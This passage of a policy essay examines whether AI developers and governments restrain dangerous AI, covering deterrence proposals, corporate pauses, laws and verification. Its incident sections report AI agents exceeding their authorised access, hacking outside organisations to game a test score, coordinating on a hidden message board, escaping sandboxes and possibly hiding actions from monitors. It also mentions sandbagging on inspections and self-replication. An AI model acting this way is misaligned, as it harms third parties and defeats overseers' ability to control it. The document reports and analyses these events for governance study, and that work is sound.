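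The attacks could escalate from hidden sabotage of a project to open cyberattacks and finally to missile strikes on data centres. To keep this from turning into a general war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on which projects are acceptable and on the consequences of breaking the rules. They also want AI-assisted inspections and data centres far from cities.

If this worked, it would weaken the main reason for racing. In the earlier illustration, a state that was 80 per cent sure it could stop its rival would expect to lose only 6 by holding back, instead of 30. It would then build only if p were below about 15 per cent, instead of 36. The state would not need to trust its rival's promises or agree with the rival about the risk.

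Critics doubt that states could make the threat work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, points out that everyone would have to believe that superintelligence was possible, that a rival would attack to prevent it, and that the attack would either succeed or lead to total war. He notes that North Korea correctly gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme. A government might also fail to notice a dangerous AI project, or prefer to ignore it.

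States also have no clear point at which to attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, argues in *Refining MAIM* that the red lines are unclear and impossible to monitor. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test, but a training run that is about to produce superintelligence may look much like an ordinary one from outside. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that states would find it harder to watch each other's progress than the proposal assumes. Some large improvements in AI have come from better training methods and software, which leave little visible to satellites.

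This kind of uncertainty could lead states to attack harmless projects, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If five states could each sabotage a project, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one would attack would be about 23 per cent.

Even a successful attack might achieve little. Mowshowitz doubts that sabotage would reliably delay a project by even a few months, and asks what those months would be worth. Developers keep backups and could improve their defences after each attack. If a state attacked once a year and each attack set its rival back six months, the rival's project would take twice as long but would still finish. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, also reject the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country that can retaliate against a nuclear attack can deter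 its enemy without having to destroy the enemy's weapons before they are ready.

The stronger threat is to bomb the data centres, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looked harmless. They think the threat could become believable if a state saw its rival's AI rapidly improving itself, because the situation would then be extremely dangerous. They compare such a moment to the Cuban missile crisis.

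Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence over racing because deterrence would slow both sides down. But they warn that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if better defences ruled out covert sabotage and cyberattacks, leaving only missiles. Mowshowitz expects such defences to improve as AI systems do more of the work and the checking.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal by arguing that powerful states would act to stop a rival from gaining a permanent advantage. They would be tempted to use sabotage with or without a plan, so agreeing on some limits first would be better. This is a good argument for hotlines, inspections and remote data centres. It is less convincing as an argument that sabotage would stop a determined state, because a government can be desperate to prevent something and still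 have no way to do it.

Sabotage would also do little to stop smaller systems. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on projects that need very large data centres, but each copy in Palisade's chain across four countries needed only one high-end AI chip. A missile strike on a data centre wouldn't remove a published model from the computers of everyone who had downloaded it.

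## What have AI developers given up when their systems went out of bounds?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both learned that their AI agents had broken into the computers of outside organisations during tests. Each company then paused some of its work. The officials who heard about Kahn's Doomsday Machine lost nothing by rejecting it, but these companies had customers, investors and close rivals, so their decisions are better evidence of what people do when they have something to lose by showing restraint. By mid-November 2026, they had postponed training and restricted what their systems could reach, and OpenAI was holding back a new model. As far as the public knows, neither had permanently given up any capability.

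### The July intrusion

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the intrusion to such training runs in May. Agents meant to work separately began leaving notes for each other on an internal server. By the end of the month, they had also gained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

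An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who handled a server failure in early July did not know about the message board. They closed the security holes they had found and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the notes. OpenAI then restarted its tests of the models' hacking ability. By 8 July, the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. The agents looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

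OpenAI let three outsiders work at its offices for six days to find out why the agents had done this. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI removed nothing from the published report that was important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the forbidden channel. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and the news agency AFP reports that nearly 700 of them joined the attack.

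Greenblatt writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the correct answers but kept going because they believed the program would also check how they had got them. It did not, so breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. Another recognised that it was probably unauthorised and paused, but continued when another agent messaged it "GO". An agent's reluctance is therefore a weak safeguard if other agents can persuade it to continue.

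This was a failure of aim, because OpenAI could not confine the agents to the test, even though they were still pursuing a good test score. OpenAI could still recall them, and it began stopping the runs once its staff noticed. The danger came from the delay of more than seven weeks between the first sighting of unauthorised internet access and the alarm in July.

OpenAI could have prevented much of this with fairly little effort. It had run the test with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. It also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for this test. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted staff more than a day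 before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

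Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but continued smaller training runs and tests. Customers could still use the models already on sale. OpenAI also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the intrusion. This was the closest it came to giving up a system permanently, but it had never planned to release that model.

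Before restarting the large run, OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It isolated its sandboxes more tightly and extended its monitoring. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run it. That expense continues after a pause ends, and it is evidence that a developer will pay for control. But monitoring is an easy safeguard to accept, because the models can still do everything they did before.

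OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. On 7 August, it concluded that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The policy requires safeguards during development for models at that level, even if the company never plans to release them, so the pause partly applied an existing rule. That rule had not covered the model behind the July intrusion, because Astra was the first model OpenAI classed as Critical.

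OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, 39 days after tracing the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had put the new requirements in place but was still holding back some smaller experiments. It also describes a test modelled on the July events, in which agents faced the hardest hacking tasks and could try to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

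That is a large improvement on the behaviour that had just caused trouble. But OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, and a model that learns to avoid one kind of forbidden shortcut can still take another. OpenAI released Astra in September with its hacking functions restricted.

### Breaches in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and that malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by 9 September.

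Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it explained on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Other training could continue. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after that post.

A misconfigured test can lead even an obedient agent to attack an outside party. On 29 July, the testing company Irregular told OpenAI about such a case. Its staff had instructed OpenAI's models to break into a simulated target and told them they had no internet access. But the models did have access, and in one test the fictional target had the same name as a real site.

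An agent in that position may be unable to tell that its target is real. At Hugging Face, by contrast, some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company and went ahead anyway. Engineers can prevent the first problem by carefully checking their test environments, but the second requires changing how the agents behave, so a company that treats every breach as a configuration error will restart too soon.

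### The September pause

OpenAI's repairs soon failed. By September, the company had cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and given them an "offline world" of saved web pages instead. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get out. The Press Trust of India reported that the model had contacted an outside chatbot.

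OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused nearly all work in which its most capable models used tools, including training, testing and internal use by staff. This pause was much broader than the one in August, although the escape was much smaller. The Associated Press connected the pause with earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites, but in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI attributed it to the escape of 20 September.

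OpenAI's pause in frontier model training ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced this three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A rival that wanted to match the pause, or a government that wanted to check it, would have had to rely on OpenAI to say when it ended.

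During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its strongest hacking agents try to break out of the training environment. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and strengthened its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. It said the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding it from the monitors. That claim does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or routes that would set off an alarm.

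Outside checks gave further reason for caution. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood had found several new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

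The most durable change is offline training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had doubted that cutting data centres off from the internet was worth the trouble for a company acting alone. He said it would effectively mean moving research teams into the data centres, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026). OpenAI went ahead with offline training, using a saved copy of the web so that models can still practise the browsing skills customers want. Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement.

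Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that the company did not say what those would be. Released agents still browse the live web for customers. OpenAI reasons that a model in training may not yet have learned to behave safely, so the company has to rely more on containment at that stage.

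### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On 28 September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the model because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a developer keeping a product off the market because it could not control the product well enough.

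OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of "holding back" models when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI is therefore describing a delay, though it has announced no end date. If it eventually releases a repaired version or a successor with the same abilities, it will have given up some months of sales. It also had GPT-6 Astra to sell in the meantime, which made waiting much easier than it would be for a company with no other good product.

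The decision still counts against the view that developers always give in to commercial pressure. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its limits in OpenAI's tests better than any earlier OpenAI model. The company could easily have assumed that the next version would do at least as well, but it tested that version and acted on a bad result. Outsiders can't tell how bad the result was, or how bad a result has to be before OpenAI holds a model back.

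### Written promises

The companies' written policies have moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs. The first version, from September 2023, required stricter protection if a model showed early signs of self-replication, defined as succeeding at half of a set of test tasks. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities.

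In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication trigger with a checkpoint for autonomy in general. A model would reach the checkpoint once it could do a wide range of software jobs that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic would then test the model further and speed up its work on safeguards, but the stricter rules would not apply automatically. The company also added a separate threshold for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Palisade's researchers noted that Anthropic dropped replication from its thresholds altogether in 2026.

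OpenAI made a similar change in 2025. Under its Preparedness Framework, the firmest requirements apply only to dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI placed self-replication in a research category for dangers that deserve study but do not yet meet all these conditions. The reasoning for that placement has become weaker, because Palisade has since shown that researchers can measure at least an AI's ability to copy itself. A self-copying AI also fits the description of an irreversible danger very well.

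Both changes have a reasonable defence. An AI that spreads by breaking into computers needs to be good at hacking, so a strict rule about hacking may catch it first. Astra's Critical rating brought extra safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also lists loss of control among the risks it covers. But the July intrusion happened below the Critical level, which suggests OpenAI set that threshold too high to serve as an early warning.

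Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in a policy rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the race models, the reason is that a company that stops alone may let a rival get there first. The exception applies when a pledge matters most, because a company with a comfortable lead can pause with little risk of being overtaken, even if it never promised to.

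Anthropic still paused some of its work within six months of dropping the pledge, so a company can show restraint without a written promise. But without one, outsiders cannot tell in advance when the company will stop, and they have no commitment to cite if they think it should have stopped.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run at the frontier. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that AI models are harder to analyse. But the proposal would reverse the usual burden of proof, because a run could continue only if somebody had shown that it was safe enough.

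### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match that commitment. An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, also called for a slowdown.

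Amodei's essay fits the policy Anthropic had adopted in February. In both, the company is willing to hold back if its rivals do too, but reluctant to do so alone. These are roughly the preferences in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, where each side's restraint depends on believing in the other's. The companies' statements don't prove that they have those preferences, since a company gives up nothing by endorsing a joint slowdown until somebody organises one.

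Embedded evaluators could provide some of the missing trust. The METR and Redwood investigators needed only six days at OpenAI to reconstruct much of what the agents had been trying to do. Evaluators who stayed could report whether the company had actually paused and whether it had met its own conditions for resuming. They would have less influence if the company could overrule them or limit what they published.

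### Delay, restriction or renunciation

| Action | How long it lasted | What the company kept | Kind of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller runs and existing products | Delay |
| OpenAI held its largest planned run | Until 28 August | Smaller runs and existing products | Delay |
| OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model behind the July intrusion | No announced end | Its other models | Restriction |
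| Anthropic stopped external hacking tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Other training and new releases | Delay |
| OpenAI stopped most tool use by its most capable models in-house | 11 days | Existing products | Delay |
| OpenAI moved frontier training offline | Still in force in November | Training on a saved copy of the web | Restriction |
| OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back on 18 November | GPT-6 Astra | Cancelled launch date, so far a delay |

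None of these is a lasting renunciation. Both companies still build and sell agents with the skills that made the breaches possible.

An optimist can fairly point out that the companies did stop. No law forced OpenAI to halt its largest run, and the simplest race models would have predicted that it would continue. Its second pause was also quicker and wider than its first, which suggests that it had learned something. Unauthorised internet access had gone unaddressed for weeks in May and June, but in September it led to a pause the same day.

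The developers also gave up fairly little by pausing. Anthropic was dealing with its own breaches at about the same time, so OpenAI risked losing less ground to at least one of its main rivals than if it had stopped alone. The agents had attacked OpenAI's own network as well as Hugging Face, which gave the company a selfish reason to act. A harder test would be for a single developer to stop for a year because of a danger that fell entirely on others.

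The record better fits the pessimistic view that the companies stopped only until they believed they had restored control. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July after repairing a server, and the agents were back on the internet almost at once. It restarted its large run in August, and another model got out in September. Each time, the company decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, and the first two times it was wrong.

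Stopping, repairing and restarting a system is a sensible way to manage a danger if each failure is small enough to recover from. OpenAI learned a lot from the July intrusion and could still switch the agents off. But if each restart carries a small chance of misjudgment, the risk adds up over many restarts, as it does over many releases.

If an AI can copy itself to machines its developer doesn't own, one wrong decision to restart it might be enough to lose control of it. One of the investigators of the July incident called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last. The unbuilt cobalt bomb is supposed to make us expect that companies would forgo a valuable system before anything had gone wrong, but they have shown only that they will respond to a warning.

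## Have governments ruled out self-replicating or irrecallable AI?

At the start of December 2026, no government was publicly known to have banned AI that can copy itself or AI that nobody can recall. Some governments require large developers to assess the danger of losing control and to report serious incidents. A company may hold a model back as a result, but building such a model remains legal. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work only after their agents had broken into other people's computers, and a government could make them stop earlier.

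### What scientists and campaigners asked for

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing and agreed on red lines, meaning capabilities or uses that developers should not build or allow. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they opposed any AI system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This included both exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.

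This wording rules out an ability, even if a system never uses it. In Palisade's experiment, the researchers approved of the copying, but the small Qwen model did it without their assistance. On a plain reading, a model that anyone can download had the ability this wording rules out by May 2026. The part about improvement is harder to apply, because developers already use AI to write code for their next models. An engineer who approves hundreds of these changes a day without reading them has little control over them, even though each one has human approval.

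*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed requiring developers to show their national authorities that a system will not cross the Beijing lines. Countries could deny market access to developers who didn't comply. No government is known to have put the Beijing wording into law.

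The World Economic Forum (2025) later published a similar proposal, which would prohibit unauthorised self-replication and breaking into computer systems. OpenAI's agents broke into computer systems in July 2026, and the decision about how to respond was largely left to OpenAI.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates, former heads of state, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They asked governments to reach an international agreement on clear, verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. They did not insist on any particular line, but suggested a ban on autonomous replication as one possibility, according to *Global call for AI red lines*, an encyclopedia article about the campaign.

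Blog Watch's *AI red lines* summarises two of the campaign's examples: people should be able to shut a system down immediately if they lose control of it, and no AI should copy itself or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. Open-weight models already fail the first requirement because nobody can switch off every copy. Fast Company (2025) reported that supporters also want developers to prove in advance, with independent verification, that a system will stay within the lines. They think legal liability after a disaster would come too late.

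Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 19 November 2026, President Trump told a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has been more open to such rules. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi calling for discussion of "globally applicable rules and standards", but he did not propose a specific ban.

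The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, went further. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did political opponents such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, a former adviser to President Obama. The statement does not mention replication or shutdown, but an AI that nobody could shut down would not meet its condition about control.

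Some politicians have taken up the demand. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November 2026 for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. No such ban has become law. The Trump administration has adopted "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general, so an American ban would have to define the term more narrowly to avoid covering every chatbot.

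### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, but it does not ban self-replication. Its preamble mentions self-replication as an example of a risk that very capable general-purpose models might create, and the Act requires the providers of such models to assess and reduce those risks.

A code of practice from July 2025 explains how companies can comply. They must always consider four risks, one of which is that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also consider any ability the model has to self-replicate. If a model's weights escape in a serious security breach, the company must report the breach within five days of learning of it. This rule expressly covers cases where a model copies out its own weights.

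Companies that sign the code promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, which is the closest the code comes to a ban. Each company writes its own criteria for that judgment, though European officials can challenge them. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model. The company could comply by switching off a closed model, but recalling an open-weight model would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

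California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since January 2026. It covers the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must publish a plan for assessing and managing such risks, including risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

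The injury requirement leaves a large gap. An AI could copy itself to a stranger's server and run there for weeks, and its developer might have nothing to report under California's law if nobody was hurt and the model hadn't deceived its developer in that way.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state legislature's original version also included something like a conditional ban, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

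China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes from a national standards committee. The first version, from September 2024, warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, replicate itself and try to take control from people. The second, a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Both versions are guidance for companies and writers of technical standards, and carry no penalties of their own.

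The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is weaker still. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An auditor might still discover that a company had ignored its own rules, which would be useful if the auditor could publish the finding.

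| Measure | Legal force | What developers must do about loss of control | Does it ban self-replicating AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act is binding, the code voluntary | Assess and reduce the risk, report escaped weights | No, but signatories may not proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable |
| California's law | Binding | Publish a plan, report harmful incidents | No |
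| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Publish a plan, report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| China's framework | Guidance | Follow general principles on keeping control | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Have internal controls and an external auditor | No |

These laws are also aimed at the largest models. The EU presumes that a model is risky enough for its strictest duties if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's threshold is 10²⁶. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token of training text. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion weights, training took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, or about 58% of the EU threshold and 6% of California's. European officials can designate a smaller model as risky, but Qwen3.6-27B,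 which copied itself through four countries, may well fall outside the main duties of both laws.

Governments have done even less to stop developers from releasing systems they cannot recall. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government encouraged companies to publish model weights so that the world would build on American models. China has also promoted open models.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

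Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. At the time, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments can easily share this aim because neither has to give up anything of its own.

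They held the first dialogue in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to meet again in November, according to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected them to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

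The planned US-China AI incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power station's computers, Chinese officials might take it for an attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks unauthorised access by an AI agent is one likely reason for a warning. He says each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

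Speed would be another problem, because a government can't pass on a warning about something the company hasn't noticed. At OpenAI, more than seven weeks passed between the first sign of unauthorised internet access and the alarm over Hugging Face.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the US-China relationship would allow. He thinks any cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that the two governments had scheduled the next round of talks for 27 November. No outcome was public by the start of December.

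### Keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons

States have come closest to renouncing a use of AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar statements in 2022.

The United States and China gave up very little by making this promise. A machine could order retaliation a few minutes sooner than a president, even if the president was dead. Those minutes matter less to both countries because they have missile submarines meant to survive a first strike, and a government can arrange for someone else to take command if its leader is killed. No company was earning money from automated nuclear launch, and leaders also have a personal reason to keep the decision for themselves, as Kahn found when officials recoiled from his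 Doomsday Machine.

A country with a small arsenal and a vulnerable leadership would give up more. A 2022 North Korean law requires the country's forces to launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. The law may refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine, but it still suggests that a government values last-moment human control less when it fears it won't survive long enough to exercise that control.

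The 2024 promise is also narrow. Armies can still use AI to interpret radar signals or recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide may have little information besides the AI's assessment. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to check that it is keeping the promise.

Trump and Xi appear to have extended the idea when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed no major military operation should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the meeting. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote only about preventing AI risks and keeping AI under human control, not about military limits.

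How much this broader promise would restrict the armed forces depends on details that neither government has given. They would lose almost nothing if a general had to approve a campaign but software could then choose thousands of targets, whereas having a person confirm every strike would remove much of the speed that makes military AI attractive. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a research institute, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

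Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump's position was unclear. On the day he spoke against global rules, Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

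A ban on self-replicating AI would be a much bigger step than either promise. The skills involved are very valuable to companies in both countries, and each government would want evidence that the other was complying.

### What inspectors would have to check

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their long-range missiles, and each used satellites to count the other's silos. This worked because a silo is large, stays in place and takes months to build. Each additional missile also had to be manufactured, which someone might notice.

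The weights of a model that can replicate itself may take up 100 gigabytes or less, which fits on a memory card. Anyone with the file can copy it in minutes. An inspector who found the file could not tell what the model could do by looking at the weights, and would have to run it on test tasks.

A model that copies itself in the test clearly can do so, but a failure is much less informative, because the inspector may have given poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the owner may have trained the model to do badly on such tests. The owner could also improve the model the day after the inspection. Only about three months separated the Claude model that usually failed Palisade's test from the one that usually passed it.

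How much inspectors would have to see depends on what exactly governments banned.

| What a ban might forbid | What inspectors would have to check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any model able to replicate | Every capable model, with repeated tests | Good coding agents would fail, and some are already public |
| Publishing the weights of such models | Public websites, and tests before publication | Leaks, theft and private sharing |
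| Copying without permission | Activity on machines that could run a copy | Such machines belong to many owners in many countries |
| Large training runs without approval | Data centres with many AI chips | Small models can replicate too |

A ban on publishing looks the easiest to check, because a company that wants people to download its model has to tell them where it is. It would also directly address the problem that published models can't be recalled. But it would take useful models away from many people who do no harm with them, and it would come too late for the models already published. A ban on the ability itself would be hard to impose without also restricting useful skills, so companies would resist it.

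### Could inspection work?

The best argument that it could is based on the chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and very few companies can make them, so governments could keep a register of who owns the chips. Large data centres also use so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what registered chips were doing. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, which is a short number computed from the weights that would differ if even one of them changed. Inspectors would read the records from a random sample of chips. The owner would have to give them a full account of the training run behind each fingerprint, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they got the same weights.

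Inspectors could catch a large violation by checking a modest sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the 10,000 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. They could do this without trusting the government or searching every building, but they would need a complete register of chips and chips whose records nobody can falsify, and neither exists yet.

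Fingerprints could also help with testing. A company could let inspectors test a model on the company's machines, without handing over the weights, and the inspectors could later check that the model in use had the same fingerprint as the one they tested. This would partly answer the objection that inspections expose secrets, but the inspectors would not know whether the company had another model elsewhere.

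By the same arithmetic, random inspections would be unlikely to find a single copy of a self-replicating model. Qwen3.6-27B needs only one chip, so if one copy were running among a million chips, a sample of 300 would have a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors could check far more chips, but that would cost more and be more intrusive. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities, but even then a single chip running a small Qwen model would fall below the limit.

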